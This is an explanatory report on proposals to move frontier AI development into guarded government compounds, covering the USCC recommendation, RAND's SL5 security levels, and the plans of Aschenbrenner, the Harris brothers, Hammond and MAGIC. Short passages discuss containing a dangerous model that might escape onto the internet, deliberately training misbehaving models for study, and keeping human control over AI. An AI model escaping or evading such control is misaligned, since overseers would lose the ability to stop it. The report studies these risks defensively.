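# Proposals to move frontier AI development into guarded government compounds

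## What would a closed government site for AI be?

A closed government site for AI would be a guarded place, under government authority, where approved people build the most capable AI models on computers disconnected from outside networks. The idea borrows from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, partly in fenced towns left off maps. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that a government AI project would start much as the bomb project had. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and by September 2026 War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project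 Mindset* described the nuclear analogy as having won out over dozens of others. Neither the commission's phrase nor Wright's specifies whether people would work or live on a fenced site.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses a strict one, in which AI must match human ability in every cognitive area. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

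### How a frontier model is made

The RAND research organisation's report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists three main inputs to a modern model: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is processing power, in practice a data centre full of specialised chips. Researchers test ideas in small experiments and write the code for a training run. The chips then process enormous amounts of text and other data, gradually adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts that data well. Those numbers are the model weights, and whoever copies them has the model. A second round of training, such as rewarding the answers human raters prefer, turns the raw model into something useful. The company then usually keeps the weights on its servers and lets customers send queries over the internet.

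A closed site could contain only part of frontier AI development. It could hold the chips, which are already kept in gated data centres, and the model weights, which are stored as files. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) put the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes and expected that size to make theft easier to notice and stop. Training data mostly needs less guarding, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from brokers, but it would still have to be brought into the site. Customers would, almost by definition, be outside.

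Algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better, are hard to guard because a person can carry them in memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some take only a few sentences to explain. They also sit in code, design documents and chat messages. A thief can run stolen weights straight away but needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training method. The thief can then use that method on every later model too.

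A fence around the data centre helps protect the model weights but does little to stop an engineer from taking ideas home. Protecting ideas as well means restricting where engineers work, whom they talk to, and perhaps where they live. These restrictions are much of what makes a closed site drastic.

### Five meanings of "Manhattan Project for AI"

An "AI Manhattan Project" can mean more public money, priority access to supplies, government direction, government ownership, or putting people, machines or both behind a guarded perimeter. The wartime bomb programme had all of these at once, which is probably why the phrase covers them all. A project could have some without the others, and people who use the phrase carefully tend to mean only some of them. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) defines it as a project that the US government initiates, that pools the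 private sector's AI computing resources, and that spends a share of national income comparable to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme. Berg and Ho deliberately leave open how secret the project would be.

Judged only by spending, Apollo is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project. Berg and Ho estimate that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025, and that NASA took about 0.8%, or $244 billion, at the height of Apollo. Apollo was also more open, with rocket launches shown on live television. A government can also pay for research without choosing what anybody builds, as it often does with university grants.

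Priority in supply moves a buyer up the queue and may cost the Treasury very little. The bomb programme used an AAA rating for this. The nearest modern equivalent is the DX rating, the US Defense Department's highest, which puts a contract ahead of a supplier's other orders. Its legal basis is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Berg and Ho, who think the Act could get power equipment to AI data centres sooner, note that the government invoked it over 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government did not take ownership of medical suppliers or fence off their sites as a result.

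Direction means that the government decides what the developers work towards. A national project, in the sense that matters for AI, is frontier AI development that a government directs, whether or not it owns the work or houses it. Direction can come without new money. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) ordered the construction of an AI platform for science, in an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order did not set out a defined budget, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. (The Genesis Mission is also a programme for applying AI to science, which is some way from a race to AGI.)

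The government could also direct AI development without owning the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse treats government control of AI as a spectrum, with a single centralised project at the far end, and explains how Washington might get there by contract. On a literal reading, the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of the materials those contracts need. If a project took up enough of the country's AI chips this way, nobody else could train a frontier model, but the companies would still belong to their shareholders. She says it is disputed whether the Act could be used this way without involving Congress or the courts. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more sceptical about a single centralised project. It argues that an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands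 of participants is unlike nuclear research, and predicts that the government will add controls one policy at a time.

The government can own a site without doing the work there. The Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles nuclear warheads, belongs to the federal government, but a private contractor runs it and its workers live in ordinary towns around Amarillo. A company could also lease federal land, build its own campus there with its own chips and models, and sell to its own customers.

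### Sequestration without a government town

In the United States, the basic unit of a closed government site is the Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building that the government has accredited for handling certain classified intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes thick concrete walls, armed guards and zones where staff may not wear even a fitness tracker. Many SCIFs are less forbidding. Defence contractors keep them in city office buildings, and the staff go home after work.

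The computers at such a site are air-gapped, meaning they have no network connection to the outside world. Managers practise compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information their task requires. Nobody sees classified material without a security clearance, which a government grants after a background investigation that can take months or even years.

The usual reference point for AI is Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels in RAND's scheme for protecting model weights. Each level is meant to defend against a class of attacker, from amateurs at the lowest level to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at the highest. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes the SL5 attacker as about 1,000 experts with years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion and access to a state's infrastructure. It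 calls for an air-gapped network in buildings that follow SCIF construction rules.

Little of the draft's plan needs a government. AI companies would run the network themselves, without state ownership. A company's own security chief would accredit the building, and the company's own vetting would replace government clearances, although Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether private vetting is good enough. The air gap would surround the whole network, which could connect several buildings over encrypted links, including an office in San Francisco, so companies could have serious security without moving to the desert.

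A closed site also need not confine all of a laboratory's staff. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that protecting model weights at SL5 would confine only the small groups who work directly on frontier models, since most work in a laboratory does not require reading the full weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the higher levels of protection for algorithmic secrets to restrict daily work more broadly, because these secrets pass through so many conversations and documents.

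Such buildings take a long time to produce, whether they are private or public. Thiergart and colleagues devote their first draft to construction, hardware and other items with long lead times, because they say nobody can retrofit these at short notice. This is one attraction of a greenfield site (land with no existing facility), where architects can design a building to be secure from the start.

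### Closed sites and closed cities

A closed site is a guarded place that restricts work, and sometimes residence, to approved people. A closed city extends this restriction to a whole town, including its families, schools and shops. Outsiders need permission to enter, and residents cannot freely leave, write or telephone. The rules apply to spouses and children as well as laboratory staff. The authorities hide the town's purpose and sometimes its existence.

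The main American sites were Los Alamos in New Mexico, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. The best-known Soviet sites were Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, which designed nuclear weapons, and Chelyabinsk-40, which made plutonium. Arzamas-16 was named after a town about 75 kilometres away. At wartime Los Alamos, according to AI Frontiers, children went to school behind the fence and the authorities monitored all communication with the outside.

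Oak Ridge shows the difference between a closed city and a closed site, because it changed from the first to the second. Until 1949 a fence enclosed the whole place, including the houses. In March of that year the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had inherited the bomb programme, opened the residential and commercial district to the public and put new checkpoints on the roads to its plants and laboratories. The secret work continued at the closed site, next to what was now an ordinary town.

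Much depends on what a closed AI site would enclose. Enclosing a server hall, an office or a neighbourhood would place very different demands on the people inside.

### Three assumptions

A government can fund AI companies, give them priority for supplies, direct their work or own them without moving them. A plan to gather frontier AI development in guarded government compounds has to assume more than that.

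A plan for a closed site assumes that the government can staff it with the right people. They would have to be willing to come, and the government would have to be willing to give them security clearances. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to rural North Dakota would go work for a startup instead.

The plan also assumes that somebody can relocate the people and the machines before the move stops mattering. The hypothetical project that Berg and Ho model would have 27 million chips of the H100 class (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023). If it ran in one place, it would draw 7.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's average of 5.7 gigawatts.

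The last assumption is that the work can continue in isolation. AI researchers are used to open networks, outside software and conferences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that the highest levels of protection would probably reshape how an AI organisation operates, because they limit travel, remote work and communication. They leave it to the organisations to judge whether the protection justifies these changes.

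A plan can depend on some of these assumptions more than others. An SL5 office in San Francisco would need hardly any relocation but a great deal of isolation, while a remote campus with ordinary internet access would need much more relocation and little isolation. The assumptions also conflict, since each restriction that tightens the isolation gives researchers another reason not to come. Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 also needed people, relocation and a degree of isolation, and they got all three, but Los Alamos did so during a world war and Arzamas-16 under Stalin.

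## What did the China commission recommend, and what has Washington done since?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) can recommend a Manhattan Project-style AGI program but cannot start one. Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time of the debate over China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Commissioner Michael Kuiken explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress approved the trade measures but wanted somebody to monitor both China and the executive branch. The 12 commissioners usually hold six hearings a year, co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then send Congress a report with recommendations that it is free to ignore. The headline of The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* therefore wrongly attributes the proposal to Congress, which had only received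 it.

### What the commission asked for

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, delivered on 19 November 2024, lists the proposal first among its ten key recommendations. The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and they specified two actions.

The commission recommended giving the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding to match, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Congress normally approves funding one year at a time, which makes it difficult for agencies to promise suppliers longer contracts. A data centre takes years to build and pay off, so a company would want a longer commitment before building one for the government. The commission did not specify an amount of funding.

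The commission also wanted the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could cover chips, electrical transformers, cooling equipment and much else. A priority rating only helps a buyer against buyers who lack one, so the more items are rated, the less each one gains. The rating applies to orders for goods and would not require researchers to relocate.

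The commission asked for some of what people mean by a "Manhattan Project for AI", namely public money and priority in supply, in pursuit of a goal that the government would set. It did not propose a site, ask Congress to fence anything off or relocate anyone, or mention security clearances. The supporting chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), repeats the same text at the front, with no further detail.

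When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, Kuiken answered that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He added, correctly, that Apollo and the Manhattan Project were contracts with industry too. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford under contract, and the University of California ran Los Alamos under another. But the government owned the land, the fences and the bombs, which Kuiken's comparison leaves out.

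Kuiken was less clear about who would own the result. The commissioners wrote of "acquiring" AGI, and he told Axios that he would rather the United States government have this capability than the Chinese one. A contract could let the company keep the model weights and sell the government access, as it would to any other customer. It could also require the company to hand over a copy, which the government would need a secure place to store and run. The recommendation might therefore lead to a closed site, depending on the terms of a contract that nobody had drafted.

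Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells software to the military. He told Reuters that energy was a bottleneck in training large models and suggested that the government and industry might work together by streamlining permits for data centres, as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. That is a sensible idea, but much more modest than building a guarded compound like Los Alamos.

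### Was China racing?

Helberg defended the proposal by saying that "China is racing towards AGI". He also argued that the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report had very little evidence for the claim about China.

The supporting chapter largely supports Lovely. Its long, detailed survey of Chinese chips, computing power and models mentions AGI only in the recommendation. USCC documents a large state effort to build an AI industry and use AI in the armed forces. Beijing published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. One estimate in the chapter puts state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 at more than $150 billion. Chinese ministries wanted to raise the country's total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025, and the government was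 steering new data centres to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. A country might do all this whether or not it was pursuing AGI.

The chapter's closest example of a state-run Chinese model is one based on Xi Jinping's political philosophy. An institute under China's internet regulator launched it for invited users, and it draws its answers from a fixed pool of official documents and outlets. The commissioners took this as a sign that the Communist Party wanted to experiment with central control over AI as a strategic asset. They may be right, but the model is hardly an attempt to build AI that is smarter than people.

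The commission itself judged that the United States was ahead. It cited a think tank's estimate that Chinese chipmakers were around five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67% of the world's cloud market, while the three largest Chinese providers held roughly 8%. The American lead in models was smaller. Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind, but by June some analysts thought that two Chinese models were, by some measures, similar to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

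A lead like this weakens the case for a crash programme to catch or overtake China. It also gives the leading side more to lose from theft, since copying is probably the cheapest way for the other side to catch up. The commission's evidence is arguably a better reason to guard American laboratories than to speed them up, but its recommendation offers money for faster development and nothing for security.

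Kuiken made an argument that does not depend on evidence of a race. He told Axios that he had urged his fellow commissioners to assume China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that it was further ahead than they had thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just startled the American industry with a cheap and capable model, which made his advice sound prescient. But no finding about China could count against such an argument. The original Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb, and the German programme turned out to be far behind. Going ahead in 1942 may still have been the right bet, because wrongly doing nothing could have caused so much harm. Anyone who wants to pursue AGI on the same reasoning should at least acknowledge that it is a gamble.

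Lovely also questioned the commissioners' understanding of the technology. They define AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that only equals people would meet the first half of this definition but not the second, so it is unclear when the programme would have succeeded. They also mention a model called "ChatGPT-3", which confuses the chatbot ChatGPT with the earlier model GPT-3. The naming error is trivial, but the inconsistent definition matters more because it describes what the commissioners wanted Congress to fund.

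The commissioners also recommend a state-directed programme despite criticising at length the inefficiency of state-directed innovation in China. They quote researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who found that most Chinese "guidance funds" (pots of state and private capital for favoured industries) disappoint because of bureaucracy, poor management and a lack of market discipline. The recommendation can be consistent with that criticism, since central direction sometimes works. China's bomb programme, Project 596, which USCC mentions as an early case of Chinese techno-nationalism, was centrally directed and succeeded. But a bomb has one customer and a fairly definite specification, and the commissioners do not explain why AGI would resemble a bomb more than it resembles a semiconductor industry.

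### The later annual reports

A year later the AGI programme had dropped out of the commission's top ten recommendations. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* lists the priorities of November 2025, starting with a new federal body for economic statecraft. One of the ten, on advanced technologies including AI, is in a classified annex, and USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) has 18 more recommendations below the top ten. This is good evidence that the commissioners ranked the idea lower, but weaker evidence that they had given it up.

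A year after making AI the subject of their first recommendation, the commissioners presented quantum technology as the field that most needed a national push. In *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (Breaking Defense, 2025), they put AI in parentheses, warning that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy.

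*Two Loops*, a USCC research paper from March 2026, still gives the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on competition in the industrial use of AI. Chinese AI companies publish many of their models for anyone to download and run. These open models need less computing power to use, so Chinese manufacturers can deploy them widely and collect industrial data as they go. The paper warns that China could gain an advantage this way even if controls on training chips succeed. A guarded American training site would not prevent this either, because the advantage would come from Chinese factories.

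The 2026 annual report came out on 18 November, according to Arab48's *تقرير أميركي* (2026). Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* describes a 705-page document about cyber operations, AI-assisted propaganda and preparations for an invasion of Taiwan. These accounts show the commission's attention to security threats, but not whether it again recommended the AGI programme. In UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the commissioners attribute the remaining gap in computing power mainly to American export restrictions, and report that Chinese companies had been getting round them by using Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule that same week to block the practice, which the commissioners had already described in 2024.

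### A laboratory in speeches and a platform for science

In January 2025 the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, talked about a national AI laboratory. This comes closer to a closed site than anything in the commission's recommendation, because a laboratory is a physical place and some existing national laboratories do secret work behind fences. But Fermilab, near Chicago, is also a national laboratory, and its physicists publish their findings. The government would have had to order the AI laboratory set up, with a location and a staff, before any frontier work could move there.

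Energy Secretary Chris Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" followed in February. His department owns the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, so he had guarded sites where he could have housed AI companies. Instead, the department got the Genesis Mission that November.

President Trump's order directs the department to assemble the Genesis Mission's scientific platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing and government scientific data. Researchers would use it to train models for particular scientific fields and to speed up experiments. Some of the supercomputers are on guarded federal land, so the mission does bring some AI work onto government sites, but the order does not require companies to train their general-purpose models or send their staff there. The department has also promoted leases of federal land for private data centres.

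### Control without a site

In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. This was probably the most forceful action it has taken against an AI company since 2024, and it required no government site. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models through an export-control order. Export controls restrict what may be sent abroad, and in AI they had mostly applied to chips. De Mooy mentions no transfer of servers or staff.

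The suspension shows that an official in Washington can halt a model running on computers the government doesn't own, provided that the company obeys. Such an order doesn't prevent theft, because the weights stay on the company's machines, behind whatever security the company has. A guarded compound would mainly address the risk of theft rather than the government's ability to halt a model.

Also in June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to draft a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. The White House has decided to keep the framework secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that officials discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites a Politico report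 that the review would cover only the top American models.

Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell where the testing happens. Government staff might query a model over a secure connection to the company, or they might run a copy on their own classified machines. In the second case, the company would still train the model elsewhere with its own staff, and only the finished model would reach a government site. The government's copy of the weights would need guarding as carefully as the original.

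De Mooy accepts that some review before release is reasonable, but she objects that the process has been informal, with no published criteria, fixed timetable or legal basis. She says it has relied instead on government pressure and, probably, on the laboratories' judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying. In the same period, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a restricted set of users for two weeks, and the government has not published how it chose the organisations approved for access. She points out that export rules for encryption have long combined public thresholds, such as key length, with secret methods of assessment. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review while keeping the tests classified.

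Semafor's columnist is less worried about the secrecy. He thinks there isn't much of a method to hide yet, because nobody can certify a model as safe, and that the real use of the arrangement is to give the government an early look at the best models. That could help with both attack and defence in cyberspace. If he is right, the government is getting some of what it might want from a national project without having to run a laboratory.

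In late September the White House took a gentler approach. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and external auditors. The accord has no legal force, and because auditors go to the companies, it leaves training runs and researchers where they were. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, but the appointment did not move any laboratories.

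Congress, the body the commission asked to act, has made little progress. Senators left for the recess before the November elections without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The proposals in Congress are mostly about inspection. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would introduce transparency rules, independent audits and security testing. De Mooy also describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

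Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework on 7 October. She would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, write safety standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test the models continuously, and auditors would check them before release. Companies would have to give the testers access and report any loss of control over autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The framework assumes that companies will keep building the models on their own premises. Cantwell also proposes a secure line to Beijing for AI emergencies, which she compares to the Soviet-era red phone.

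## Which plans would put researchers and data centres behind a fence?

The commission asked for contracts and priority in supply, and Congress has mostly discussed inspections. The plans to move AI researchers behind a fence come from outside government. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that such a move would happen. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the AI and national security consultancy Gladstone AI, worked out what it would take in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Two proposals from 2023 would isolate the computers but don't clearly require the researchers to relocate. Only *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes housing for the researchers, in a fictional compound in China.

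### A few hundred researchers in the desert

According to Fortune (2025), Aschenbrenner wanted his essay to work like the Long Telegram, the 1946 cable in which the diplomat George Kennan warned Washington about the Soviet Union. He wanted governments and investors to see how soon AGI might arrive and what the United States could lose by falling behind. Harris and Harris recount that OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking, and that he had written an internal memo criticising the company's security.

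In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects Washington to act late and then very fast, as it did in March 2020, when the country shut down for Covid within weeks and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He imagines a series of shocks that push officials towards a government project. An AI might help a novice make a biological weapon, or the government might discover that Chinese spies have been inside the leading laboratories. He writes that by "late 26/27/28" a core team of "a few hundred researchers" will move to a secure location and a trillion-dollar computing cluster will be built in record time. No laboratory had moved by early October 2026, when that period was just beginning.

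Espionage is his main reason for moving them. He thinks that a private company probably cannot protect its models once stealing them becomes the top priority of China's Ministry of State Security, and that the intelligence agencies will have to help. The core team would face "extreme vetting" and constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF, and have "reduced freedom to leave". The government would also guard the data centres. He also argues for a national project because superintelligence would be a weapon that no chief executive should command, startups racing each other would skimp on safety, and somebody has to stop hostile states from using superintelligence to hold the world hostage. These other arguments support government control, but they would apply equally if the researchers stayed in San Francisco.

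Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a forecast of what the government will do. But he also calls the project the only sane option and says an early start would be better than a late one, so it is fair to treat the essay as a plan as well as a prediction.

He is fairly moderate on ownership. He allows that the military might employ the researchers directly, but he expects something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government. The laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He points out that the American government never lets a private company possess a finished nuclear weapon, so his project would give companies an unusually large role in a technology he compares to nuclear weapons. He doesn't say who would own the model weights.

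He assumes that the researchers will come. He says it will be their duty and that the secure facility won't be so bad, because San Francisco already feels like a college town where the same small circle of AI researchers works all day and meets again at weekends. He signs off "See you in the desert, friends" but names no site. The college-town comparison covers only colleagues, and he never mentions families, though many researchers have partners with careers or children in school. He also doesn't explain "reduced freedom to leave", which could mean asking permission for a holiday, handing in a passport or being unable to resign, and a researcher who accepts the first might refuse the last.

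The figure of a few hundred depends on his forecast of AI's capabilities. Situational Awareness predicts that a hundred million AI systems will be automating AI research by around the end of the decade, making most of the laboratories' human staff redundant. If that is right, a site the size of a small boarding school could hold all the researchers the project needs; otherwise, the site would need many more engineers and data specialists. He gives no figure for guards, cooks or the technicians who keep the cluster running, and he doesn't say whether the cluster would be in the same place as the researchers. He also wants allies to join, and names Google DeepMind in Britain, but doesn't say whether its staff would move to an American site.

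### Why research would have to leave the city

The Harris brothers investigated for a year and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers, data-centre builders and researchers at the leading laboratories. They examine what a government-backed superintelligence project would have to get right, and recommend starting on much of it even if the government never launches one. Most of their interviewees are anonymous and they redacted long passages, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence.

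These plans start from the claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. The public evidence they cite is weaker. It includes a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and a Chinese hacking group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. The stronger claims, including one that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, come from unnamed insiders and former officials. These claims may well be true. One former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone copy some of the company's most valuable secrets, and said managers left them unfixed for months.

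The data centres looked just as exposed. After touring one in November 2024, Harris and Harris reported a special forces operator's estimate that an attacker could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The facility was worth about $2 billion, and its security chief guessed that repairs would take six months to a year. This particular weakness is no reason to move, because fixing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

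Other weaknesses are harder to fix in an existing building. Computers leak faint electromagnetic, acoustic and vibration signals, and an attacker who records them can sometimes work out what the machine is doing, a threat security specialists call TEMPEST. The brothers watched a demonstration in which hackers reconstructed the design of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone. To defend against such attacks, architects have to keep the servers away from the building's walls, which changes the layout of the whole campus. Several teams were studying whether an existing data centre could reach the necessary standard, and had tentatively concluded that it could not.

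Harris and Harris want new data centres on greenfield sites, for example in "Middle America". More empty land around a building makes it harder for spies to watch or enter, and fewer bystanders would be hurt in an attack. Research, including work on algorithms, would have to move too, because in a crowded city a spy can pass for an ordinary business tenant and aim a laser microphone at an office. Researchers told the brothers that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient and take ten minutes to explain, so one overheard conversation could be worth billions of dollars.

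Moving to the countryside protects better against microphones than against insiders. Harris and Harris describe at length how the Chinese state pressures researchers through their relatives and property in China. They therefore also want continuous monitoring of staff and their communications, with inspections of personal phones and laptops. They don't say whether researchers would live on the site or could leave it at weekends.

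A lot would therefore depend on vetting. The brothers think the government takes too long to grant Top Secret clearances and that its investigators miss useful information, some of it public. They want private firms to run faster checks instead, and an executive order to link the results to access and let laboratories dismiss people who failed. A senior researcher at one laboratory told them that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. The brothers would therefore expand Limited Access Authorization, a programme that helps the national laboratories hire foreigners. They acknowledge that the project would lose some of its best people because of stricter vetting. Their plan for researchers who fail is less clear, because they redacted their description of the tools the government could use.

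Harris and Harris admit that some researchers used to San Francisco would not move somewhere remote to live under surveillance. They suspect that many of the best would come anyway, because these people regard superintelligence as a calling and would hate to be left behind. One of their anecdotes supports this a little. During a laboratory tour, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and urged him to recommend nationalising frontier research, although nobody was asking that researcher to move somewhere remote.

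The brothers acknowledge that surveillance, phone inspections and detailed questions about family "slow down research and frustrate researchers", and write that losing to China through excessive security would be as bad as losing through theft. They want industry to build tools that make secure work less of a nuisance, with public subsidies if necessary. They thought workable prototypes could be ready within a year but declined to describe them, so it is hard to judge whether this was realistic.

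Harris and Harris have similar doubts about the government as a manager. They think that if one department oversees the project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, power supply and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some officials, did not think the government could run such a fast-moving project from day to day. The brothers would limit the government to high-level supervision, plus close monitoring of security, the chain of command and whether humans can still control the AI.

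AI companies would build the models in a public-private partnership. Private investors would help pay for the work and earn returns from any models the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund.

Unlike Los Alamos, the site could not be secret. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that its power use would reveal it. The brothers would accept this and add an offensive team to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the start, because they don't believe anyone can build a perfectly secure site. This would make their project much more dangerous than a guarded campus. They acknowledge that the disruption could escalate the conflict, but argue that China would eventually retaliate against any American superintelligence effort, public or private.

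In April 2025 the brothers thought that construction of a secure, gigawatt-scale data centre might have to start within a few months for the project to matter. They argued that gas turbines could supply 3 to 5 gigawatts if the government exempted the site from environmental rules. Energy Department staff had told them that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt in one place over the next couple of years, but the brothers guess that the staff were considering only low-carbon power.

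The brothers would also prefer to keep the computing in one region, because intelligence specialists told them that spies could tap the links between distant campuses, even on private fibre. Encryption might help, but the brothers suspect that governments have broken a common form of it or soon will, though they admit they have no inside information. Thiergart and colleagues' plan for a San Francisco office relies on such links, so a good part of the case for relocation depends on whether the links are secure.

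### Isolating the machines

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond proposed air-gapped, government-owned data centres. He was little concerned with foreign spies and mainly wanted to prevent a dangerous, powerful model from escaping onto the internet.

Hammond would sort AI work into tiers of risk, as biologists do with their laboratories. Companies could freely do low-risk work, which covers nearly all commercial products. For models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept safety tests and audits, and keep the weights private. They could do the riskiest work, including the largest training runs, only in the guarded government data centres. Read literally, these tiers would now put much ordinary frontier development under government control, because the leading models are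 far beyond GPT-4, though Hammond wanted the limits to stay flexible.

Researchers in these data centres would train models larger than companies could justify commercially, and deliberately train some of them to misbehave. Hammond wanted to learn what such models could do years before they became affordable. He thought several billion dollars would be enough, and compared this with $24 billion for the whole Manhattan Project. The $24 billion adjusts only for inflation, while Berg and Ho's much larger figure scales the project's peak year of spending to today's economy. Several billion dollars would no longer buy a lead over the private sector, since Harris and Harris expected the large cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

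Hammond admits that such an experiment could accidentally produce a superintelligence. He answers that if controlling one is as hard as the pessimists think, either humanity is doomed anyway or the project will find solid evidence for shutting it down. This is a weak argument for going ahead soon, because researchers who waited might have better methods of control.

Hammond's post for the Foundation for American Innovation would require the heads of the leading companies to cooperate in a joint venture under the Energy Department or another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The plan calls for data centres around the country, only some of them top secret, and would let outside academics study large models. Hammond doesn't say how many people would work in the secret data centres, for how long, or whether anyone would relocate. But researchers have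 to be on site to use air-gapped computers, so at least some would have to travel to these data centres or move close to them.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single advanced AI facility for the whole world. Countries would sign a treaty banning AI training above a set amount of computing power anywhere else. The facility would be somewhere neutral and stable, such as Singapore. Its staff would start with models at roughly the level of GPT-4, try to build safer versions, and stop if they could not prove they were safe. The proposal does not address how to persuade the United States and China to sign.

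Hausenloy and colleagues suggested setting the ban's limit at 10<sup>24</sup> operations (single arithmetic steps) per training run, well below the frontier. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 20 times as many. The public was already using GPT-4 when the proposal came out, so MAGIC would have taken over the leading companies' work immediately.

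Under the proposal, scientists would accept compartmentalisation, background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". At nuclear facilities, according to the proposal, this monitoring can cover finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. Scientists would also sign non-disclosure agreements, which they could be imprisoned for breaking, and clauses barring them from similar AI projects after they left.

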